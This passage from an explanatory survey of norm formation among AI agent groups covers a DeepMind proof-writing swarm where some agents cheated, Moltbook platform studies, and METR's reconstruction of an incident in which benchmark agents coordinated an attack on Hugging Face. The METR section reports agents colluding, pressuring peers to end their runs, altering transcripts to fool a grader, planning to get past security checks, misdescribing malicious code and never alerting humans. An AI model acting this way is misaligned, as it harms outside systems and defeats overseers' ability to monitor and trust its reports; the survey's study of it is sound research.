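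The Next Web points out that the channels that carried the exploit also made the protest possible, and argues that cutting them would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is only partly convincing. One determined agent might have used up the remaining problems alone, but without the library, most of the other cheating agents would have had to discover the flaw themselves. Keeping each proof out of the library until it passed a second check would have slowed the spread while leaving the channel open.

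### A norm, or just the prompt?

The whistleblowers may have refused to cheat because their prompt required genuine proofs. This is a simpler explanation for the protest than the emergence of a norm of honesty.

Obedience explains the complaints less well, because the prompt did not ask agents to police one another. But it did make complaining easy by casting them as scientists at a conference and giving them a channel for grievances. Their anger may also be what Anagnou and Salge call emulated stake, picked up from human writing about scientific fraud. Prover-phi suspected that the open problems were there "to test for exploitation and alignment", so it may also have protested to make a good impression on evaluators.

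By Bicchieri's definition, people's willingness to follow a social norm depends on whether others follow it. The whistleblowers kept refusing to cheat after seeing others do it, which is closer to obedience or a private moral rule. The converts reacted to what others did, but prover-mu's stated reason was that the threat was empty, and an agent that obeys only threats would behave the same way. The whistleblowers clearly expected others to comply and tried to enforce the rule, but their efforts did not reduce the cheating. The run therefore shows attempted enforcement of a rule the experimenters had supplied.

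The spread of cheating did not by itself make it a norm either, because agents would also have to expect it of one another. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, some agents cheated after a teammate's admission that included the words "Everyone does it". Of these, 14% called cheating normal, and one wrote that "the team norm" was to cheat on broken tests. Among agents that cheated beside a silent teammate, 3% called it normal. But the supposed norm rested on one message from one teammate. Agents may use the word to excuse themselves, and only their later behaviour towards honest teammates could show whether they meant it.

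The same experiment suggests that whether an agent reports others depends largely on its model. The two Claude models mentioned the teammate's cheating in about nine in ten of their final reports to the user, while the other models did so in at most a fifth. Hardly any agent criticised the teammate directly, though the prompt had told the agents not to discuss their tasks with one another.

Following the prompt cannot be the whole explanation for the DeepMind run, since all 100 agents had the same core prompt and 14 broke its central rule. The differences must come from their personas, from what each agent happened to see and from chance. Three further experiments would help to separate a norm from obedience:

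- Remove the sentence about genuine proofs and keep everything else. If the protests disappear, the prompt was producing them.
- Give a single agent a recorded copy of the library, with the false proofs in it. If it complains as often as agents in the swarm did, the complaints do not depend on live contact.
- Plant one objection early in some runs. If agents that read it object more often than agents in the other runs, protest is spreading from agent to agent.

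Only the third would show a norm being passed on.

### Ostrom's principles and the repeat runs

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. The DeepMind agents lacked three things her principles call for: penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, accessible ways to settle disputes, and a say for members in making the rules.

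Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as the shared resource, which false proofs pollute. The stock of unsolved problems fits Ostrom's examples even better, because a problem taken by one agent was lost to the rest, like a fish caught from a lake. A remedy for one resource might not protect the other. Deleting false proofs cleans the library, but honest agents can try again only if the problems are also reopened.

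Agents also differ from villagers in ways that affect how punishment works. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that agents share, points out that some agents keep no memory between sessions and that disapproval has little effect on them. The proposal therefore combines graduated sanctions with technical enforcement and lets agents look up their current standing.

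tbreak reports that the split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, so it was not a freak result. Recurring groups need not have the same sizes, though, and the counts of 9, 5, 24 and 62 describe one run.

A larger follow-up by Google DeepMind, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, appeared on 4 December 2026 and tested the claim about institutions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), it covered more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. In groups without tools for governing themselves, 44 to 50% of proofs were false, close to the 48% (34 of 71) in the first study. With the tools, agents retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. This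 strongly supports the view that the first swarm lacked the means to stop cheating more than the will to do so. However, the study averaged only five or six runs per condition, and a perfect record in six runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

The tools also had a serious weakness, because a dishonest coalition that made up about half the group could take over the peer juries and expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

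A calculation with the first study's numbers shows that a coalition much smaller than half the group can sometimes win a jury. If a randomly drawn jury of five decides by majority and cheats always vote together, the 14 cheats will hold a majority on about 2% of juries drawn from all 100 agents, and on about 25% of juries drawn only from the 38 agents that knew about the flaw.

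## Observing agents on a public platform

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the prompt for every agent in their swarm. Researchers who study agents on a public website usually don't know what an agent's owner told it to do, or even whether the agent wrote its own posts, but they can observe a very large population that nobody assembled for an experiment. Much of this work concerns Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

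Moltbook works like the human discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. A timer called the heartbeat prompts each agent to visit the site.

Researchers can download each post's text, author, time and votes, but they cannot see the agents' prompts, their chains of thought or the posts they read without replying. They therefore have no baseline for how the agents behave alone, and no list of the agents that saw somebody break a rule.

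The number of agents on Moltbook is uncertain. The platform reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 that had posted or commented by October. The paper also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts.

### What the methods measure

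To find common topics, researchers convert each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program then groups similar posts into clusters. Templates are easier to find because a text search picks up repeated titles or fixed strings of code. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) combines topic analysis with measures of sentiment, style and who talks to whom.

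Researchers draw a network with a link from each commenter to the author of the post. Two studies found that agents rarely returned each other's comments. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that they did so in 2.9% of pairs. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Conventions could still form among agents that seldom converse, because an agent can copy a habit from a post it never answers.

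A third method is to track each agent's language over time to see whether contact with other agents changes it. A fourth is to classify replies to risky posts, such as those urging agents to run a command, as warnings, compliance or something else. These two methods come closest to testing for norms, and studies using them have reached opposite conclusions.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

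Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to social reward, converge on the norms of their communities and enforce them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) find that agents interact a great deal without influencing one another.

| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 27 January to 28 February | Launch to 8 February |
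| Agents | 148,335 | 38,830 that had posted |
| Posts | 1,044,201 | 290,251 |
| Mass-produced posts | Kept | Removed if repeated more than 1,000 times unchanged |
| What they looked for | Similar posts within a community, and complaints about unwanted ones | Changes in an agent's posts after votes or comments |
| Baseline for the effect of votes | None | The same posts with their votes shuffled |

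To find norms, Feng and colleagues clustered the posts in each of 189 communities and gave a language model the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster. The model classified 406 of the 861 clusters as showing a clear norm, and 130 communities had at least one such cluster.

Similar posts need not reflect a norm, however. One owner's script could produce a whole cluster. Similar agents might also settle in the same community without adapting to it, and 86% of the agents took part in only one. Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgement by confirming that clusters it had described as being about a token called "mbc-20" did consist of posts with that token's code. This shows that the model described these posts correctly, but it does not show that agents expected one another to write them.

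That token accounts for 57% of all posts in the dataset. Agents created units of it by posting a short line of code, and on 9 February they posted 356,389 such lines, 96% of the day's posts. The evidence of enforcement comes from the reaction to these posts. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them, of which 305 were complaints, including one about "mbc-20 mint spam" and the absence of real conversation.

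The complaints show that some agents, or their owners, objected. The complaints did no measurable harm to the agents posting tokens, and the study does not test whether those agents changed their behaviour. Feng and colleagues treat complaints from communities the flood had not reached as enforcement across communities, but agents could complain about spam in their feeds without sharing a rule. Researchers could test this better by planting a post that breaks a rule and comparing the responses with those to matched posts that break none.

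Li and colleagues tested instead whether votes steer what agents write. They took ten successive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successes and further from the failures:

net progress = increase in distance from failures + decrease in distance from successes

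If the distance from the failures grows from 0.45 to 0.50 and the distance from the successes shrinks from 0.45 to 0.40, net progress is 0.10. An agent's subjects also change for other reasons, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling the votes among the ten posts. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, with averages near zero. In a second test, agents that commented on a post did not write more like that post afterwards than like a random post from the same day.

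These tests have better baselines, but they would miss many norms. A rule such as "never post a password" affects what an agent leaves out and hardly changes its usual subjects. An agent that already followed a community's custom when it arrived would show no change either. The vote test also needs at least twenty posts from an agent, but the average author had written between seven and eight. The data stop the day before the token flood, so they exclude the event that all of Feng and colleagues' evidence of enforcement comes from.

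The two studies conflict less over norms than they appear to. A community can contain recurring kinds of post because agents arrive with those habits, even if no agent changes through contact with others. The disagreement about reward is more serious, since both studies test whether votes affect later behaviour.

Feng and colleagues found that the agents with the most karma, a score based on votes, wrote about 60% of their posts after their most popular one. For those with less karma the figure fell to about 35%. Some of this difference would arise by chance. If an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the average share written afterwards is

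(n − 1) / 2n

This gives 33% for an agent with three posts and 47.5% for one with twenty, so agents that post more will seem more sensitive to reward. Chance alone cannot raise the average above 50%, but faster posting later in the month could, because the platform sped up the heartbeat on 5 February.

They also report that 71% of agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most popular post. But agents strayed from these descriptions over time anyway, and any agent that joined the token craze would have done so with or without votes. Shuffling the votes, as Li and colleagues did, would show how much of the effect remains. Until someone does this, the evidence that votes change what agents write about is weak. Li and colleagues did not measure whether votes make agents post more, so that question is still open.

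### Replies to risky posts

Manik and Wang studied 39,026 posts on Moltbook and coded the replies. About 18% of the posts urged readers to do something, and according to Feng and colleagues' summary, these were significantly more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, is less reassuring about how agents respond to attacks. Many of the attacks tried to manipulate agents through conversation, and the researchers classed 17.0% of responses as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant.

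Both results can be true, because warnings can be more common under risky posts and still be rare. Neither shows that the warnings come from a norm. Developers train models to caution people about dangerous commands, so agents that have never used Moltbook might write the same warnings.

Copied replies can also inflate the number of warnings. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of all comments were copies of templates, so it is safer to count each distinct text once per operator, when the operator is known.

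Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for enforcement in votes and found no evidence of it, with only 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments. Feng and colleagues counted complaints, so the two studies disagree partly because they measured different sanctions. An agent might object in words but never downvote, particularly if its instructions don't tell it to.

### When the platform writes the pattern

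Moltbook publishes its own instructions for agents. An agent's owner installs a file called skill.md, which tells the agent to keep fetching a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and to follow it step by step. An edit to heartbeat.md can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents on the same day.

Some of the site's apparent customs come straight from these files. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63% of all posts were in one community, "general", which was the community used in every example post in the instructions. Many agents also wrote affectionately about "my human", and the instructions had suggested that they share something they had helped "your human" with.

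To trace such effects, Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instruction files and compared the site before and after six changes. These were the clearest shifts:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
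| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzles before posting, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits and to explicit steps in the checklist, and mostly ignore general advice. The general conclusion is convincing, but the individual effects are less certain because each change reached every agent at the same time, with no comparison group. The limits on new agents began one day before the token flood. Agents that joined to create tokens would post and seldom comment, which could also explain why newcomers' comments collapsed while their posts hardly changed. The fall in posting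 after 1 March also partly reversed a surge that had begun a few days earlier.

The evidence on voting is even weaker. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents neglected upvotes until the new checklist told them to upvote what they enjoyed. But agents had already cast millions of upvotes before the change, and the share of comments with at least one upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days of data after it.

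Instructions can also inflate the apparent amount of discussion. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports Zenity Labs' finding that the heartbeat made agents return every half hour to reread and comment on the same posts.

A researcher can avoid some of this uncertainty by putting agents with known instructions on the site. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one agent, Sentinel, was told to avoid provocative posts and not to follow instructions in other agents' posts. Sentinel's silence on a risky post is therefore not evidence of a norm on Moltbook. Changing one instruction at a time would show which behaviours depend on each one.

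### Telling people from agents by their timing

An owner can tell an agent to post something immediately, and people could also post as any agent while Moltbook's database was unprotected. This matters most for the posts that made the site famous, in which agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. Zhang and colleagues describe the religion as part of a society that developed spontaneously, but Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of these episodes.

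Ning Li's method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent woken this way should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap.

Suppose an agent's gaps are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. Their mean is 30, and they differ from it by 0, 1, −1 and 0. The squared differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing by 30 gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02.

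If a second agent's gaps are 5, 90, 12 and 240 minutes, the mean is 86.75, the standard deviation is 94.6 and the coefficient of variation is 1.09. Ning Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting, so the first agent looks autonomous and the second looks human-prompted.

The data run to 5 February and cover 22,020 agents. Only 7,807 of them had posted the three times needed to calculate a score. About 27% of these counted as autonomous and 37% as human-prompted, with the rest in between. Irregular agents were somewhat more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts. This supports the method only weakly, because people can also automate promotion. Ning Li had no set of posts whose origin was known.

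An agent can look irregular without any human prompting:

- **Outages.** Moltbook went offline after the security breach. An agent that posted every 4 hours, except for one gap of 44 hours, would have gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44. Its coefficient is 1.33.
- **A new timetable.** An agent that posted at every heartbeat might have four gaps of 240 minutes and then, after the change on 5 February, twelve of 30 minutes. Its coefficient is 1.10, although it never missed an appointment.
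- **Selective posting.** Agents need not post each time they wake. If an agent posts at random on a share *p* of its visits, its coefficient tends towards √(1 − p). Posting on a quarter of visits gives 0.87, close to the median of 0.86 that Ning Li found.
- **Bursts.** Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, counting comments as well as posts. They classed 99 as irregular, but many acted several times a minute, which points to scripts.

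Human prompting can also go undetected when a person schedules prompts at regular intervals, or writes a single post through an agent that otherwise keeps to its timer. An agent with only three posts can never count as human-prompted, because the coefficient as calculated here cannot exceed 1 when there are only two gaps between posts.

The outage also weakens Ning Li's main check on the method. When the site returned, agents had to log in again with their owners' help, and 88% of those that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 37% overall. Ning Li takes this to confirm that people were operating them. But any agent that posted both before and after the outage has a long gap in its record, which raises its score. The comparison group includes agents without this gap, because they posted only before or only after the outage. Excluding the outage when calculating the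 scores would remove the problem. The length of the outage is also in doubt. Ning Li gives 44 hours, but the stated times of closure and restart are about 68 hours apart, and Li and colleagues recorded heavy activity on a day when the site was supposedly offline.

Ning Li's conclusion that the famous episodes were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is stronger than the timing evidence supports. Of six themes from these episodes, three first appeared in posts by agents with irregular posting times, one in a post by an agent in the middle range, and two in posts by agents with too few posts to classify. Since 73% of classifiable agents were not clearly autonomous, four classifiable agents chosen at random would include no clearly autonomous agent 29% of the time. The first agent to use a keyword may also have had little to do with how the theme spread. The open database and the ease of prompting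 agents are good reasons to doubt that they acted alone, but do not establish who wrote any particular post.

Timing works better for detecting coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Ning Li's data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, although they arrived about 12 minutes after the post on average. Quick reactions to new posts would not easily explain this, so a single operator probably controlled the accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account owned just one agent and concluded that Moltbook had no such operators, but one person can open many X accounts.

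### Moltbook after its first weeks

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued Moltbook's registry of agents "tethered to human owners". The registry could help researchers group accounts by owner, but it would not show whether the owner or the agent wrote a post.

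De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook between 27 January and 6 October. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch and had fallen by more than 90% by October. Agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining daily. Most published findings about norms on Moltbook therefore describe an unusual launch period, when newcomers, token schemes and changing instructions all arrived together.

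The later data confirm that discussions are shallow. As a discussion grows, it gains more direct replies to the original post but very few longer exchanges. Comments become less frequent as a post ages, much as they do on human platforms, and this pattern was similar in monthly samples from February to August.

Voting differs more from human behaviour. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many (10^0.79) on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including saturated votes and the author's standing, but did not identify the cause. One possible cause is the early checklists, which included commenting but not voting. If so, the relationship between comments and upvotes should have changed after 1 March, when upvoting became an explicit step.

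These measurements do not show whether agents adopted or enforced a norm, so the longer record does not yet settle the dispute between the first studies. With it, however, researchers could run a better test by repeating the shuffled-vote analysis on agents that stayed for months, leaving out duplicated posts, and comparing periods when the instructions did not change.

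## Reconstructing a real incident from agents' records

Researchers studying Moltbook could read what agents posted, but not the reasoning behind it. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had the agents' messages and, for nearly every sender, a transcript that included its chain of thought. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining this material and published their findings on 26 August. Nobody had set up the collective they describe, and within hours its members began inventing rules for working together.

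### How isolated agents found one another

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret piece of data. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

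OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all installed software from the same server and could leave text there for each other. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack that gained access to Hugging Face's servers and private data.

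The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of those that used the board joined the attack, and of the 533 on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% joined quickly. But OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. Even if that means only 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The board's users were also unrepresentative, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat, which is how they found the board.

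Some agents soon began managing others. The founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%, but many agents were clearly not choosing their work independently.

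### Formats, mailboxes and signatures

Almost every message began with "zz", typically followed by a word for the type of message, such as ASK or ANSWER, then the sender's name and, at the end, a place to reply. The prefix was useful because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. But "zzz" would have worked as well, so the choice was partly arbitrary, as Lewis's definition of a convention requires. The messages METR quotes from a board that agents had started about five hours earlier have no "zz" and use hyphens where the later ones use underscores. That board used a different part of the system, which may explain the difference.

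The investigators used the prefix to pick out messages from about 20 million entries, so every message they selected had it. This could have made the convention look universal when it was not. METR therefore worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

Mailboxes took longer to catch on. The board's main list became unwieldy as it filled up, and on 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages. It announced the mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the second agent noted that mailboxes were "not the existing convention" and considered introducing a new one. Minutes later, it tried to write to another agent's mailbox,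 found that it didn't exist, and went back to the main list.

The colleague first wrote to the new mailbox about five hours later, and eventually created its own. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second invention, when an agent inspected another's mailbox, called it a new convention in its reasoning and made its own. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. Only the transcripts show that two agents invented mailboxes separately and that the first attempt failed. A graph of mailboxes over time would probably have looked like a single idea spreading steadily.

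Signatures spread much faster because they followed an accident. The board let anyone post under any name, and on the morning of 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. A coordinator then announced that future go-aheads would need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check against a published key. Nineteen agents published keys within two and a half hours, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. Some agents verified the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

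Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July also signed their messages, a practice they learned from the first group. METR did not study this later period, but a practice that passes to new members is better evidence of a convention than one that a few members adopt at the same time.

### Holds and vetoes

Agents also made rules about shared files and equipment. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. An item could have an owner, and only the owner was allowed to change it.

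In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that file. It asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It then looked up how the team had dealt with an earlier absence, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

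A different agent proposed a riskier action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, so it proceeded. It technically followed the rule but made a veto almost impossible. A researcher who counted proposals and objections would record this as an unopposed proposal.

One veto did stop an agent on ethical grounds. The agent had found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and it considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the objecting agent was probably taking part in the attack itself.

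Holds resemble conventions more than social norms, because agents with a common goal all lose when they overwrite one another's work. They still caused friction. One agent found its files changed despite a HOLD and, in METR's paraphrase, blamed someone "reckless or malign". Another noticed many agents violating a hold and decided to respect it anyway, which looks more like obeying an instruction than following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

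These cases show that agents invoked rules and sometimes kept them, but not how often. METR counted 3,810 coordination messages, a category that includes holds and vetoes along with plans and claims to tasks. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to list every hold, find the agents that had read each one, and check which of them later changed the item it covered.

### Pressure to sacrifice a run

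Some experiments useful to the group could end the run of the agent that carried them out. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One early volunteer tried a risky test after another agent urged it to, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to run a similar experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent replied that the result would save "hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, though METR did not establish whether it ran the experiment. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run after others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW".

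This looks like a social norm, since agents expected sacrifices of one another and rebuked one that hesitated. However, many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had seen the answer to their task in a forbidden way, believed the grader would disqualify them for it and called themselves "poisoned". The agent with the large budget reasoned, "own utility maybe already near zero". These agents were wrong, because OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained their answers.

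Comparing agents that thought they were poisoned with those that did not would show how much they were willing to give up. One case suggests that this willingness had limits. An agent that had invented one of the risky experiments and inspired others to try it removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the danger to its task too great.

The agents needed less pressure to share what they had learned. They often posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice agents using the others' work without contributing. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one helped another in return for the same favour.

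### Why agents joined and why none told a human

METR had AI analysts classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
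| See what might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The categories also leave out imitation, though at least one agent gave it as a reason: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The table therefore cannot show how much agents were influenced by what others did.

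Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but in most cases these doubts did not change what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans produced ten results, of which three to six were genuine. None of these agents alerted a human. Even if the search found only half of the genuine cases, there would be at most 12 in about 1,300 transcripts, or under 1%. According to one of METR's AI analysts, the agents thought that reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some reported to the message board instead. For example, one agent that found an exposed private key asked the board for urgent containment.

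In the DeepMind swarm, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents protested, but their prompt had given them a channel for complaints. The models and tasks also differed, and the Hugging Face agents had mostly found the board while trying to cheat. Giving only some agents a reporting channel would show how much of the silence was due to the lack of one.

### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents aimed most of their deception at a grader that did not exist. After reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a language model would review their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in making parts of them misrepresent what had happened. These alterations were small tests that the investigators found easy to spot.

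This was preparation for deception or, at most, an attempt at it, because there was nobody to form the false belief. Wherever METR found a reason for the tampering in the agents' chains of thought, the agents were targeting the automated grader rather than people. But human investigators read the same transcripts, so a larger and subtler alteration meant for the grader would have misled them too.

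The agents do not seem to have tried to falsify their chains of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read those too. METR does not know why. This helped the investigation because the altered records alone would not have shown whom the agents were trying to deceive.

Attempts to mislead people were rare and mostly minor. In the clearest case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as a temporary diagnostic. Another agent considered not posting a method on the board, apparently to avoid heavy use that would prompt somebody to fix the weakness. Agents often planned how to get past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step.

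The agents also misled one another by mistake. After two waves of unexplained system resets, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no reset came at that time. The others acted on a false belief, but the agent that caused it was overconfident rather than deceptive.

### Matching messages to their authors

The investigation began with a copy of the board, which contained about 1.2 million entries starting with "zz". Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so these entries amounted to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the amount of communication about seventeenfold.

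The investigators needed transcripts to learn who had written the messages and why. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face. The investigators could find who wrote only three of these, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found who wrote six, so most of the relevant activity was missing from the set.

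OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple rule to select agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a probable author. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true untraced share of up to 4.7%.

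Only the fuller set of transcripts showed the investigators that agents had succeeded in altering records and let them follow the large joint projects from start to finish. A study that selects transcripts by looking for the most dramatic events is likely to miss how those events came about.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the rest. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimated five-hour gap between the two inventions of the mailbox is probably reliable. For events only minutes apart, an agent's remark that it is copying something is better evidence of the order than the estimated times.

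The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve behaviours, such as helping peers, deceiving humans and altering records. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol read every part of every transcript, listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and some chosen at random, looked further into the transcripts and wrote a summary. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

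### AI analysts with a stake in the story

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so people could not have read them all. The investigation relied on AI analysts, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the altered records, and a later search designed to find them still missed some known cases. The 7% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

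The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face without making clear that the act was deceptive. A second analyst, which METR asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. Those agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval was a poor reason to consider the act less serious. A researcher who had read only the summaries might not have noticed this bias.

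Both analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR found no case in which its analysts lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, though that model might miss some of the same things. Planting examples of deception in the records would show how many the analysts miss.

The records are also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the system to edit the board, although METR found no sign that they had done so. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many of the published "quotations" are paraphrases and unsuitable for studying the agents'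 wording. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down, so the fall in activity that followed is not evidence that the agents had lost interest or that their rules had failed. The period METR studied ended the next day, but METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents broke into more of the company's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

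### Training, peers or shared dispositions

An explanation of the incident has to cover why the agents began to communicate and why they worked so hard for the group once they had met.

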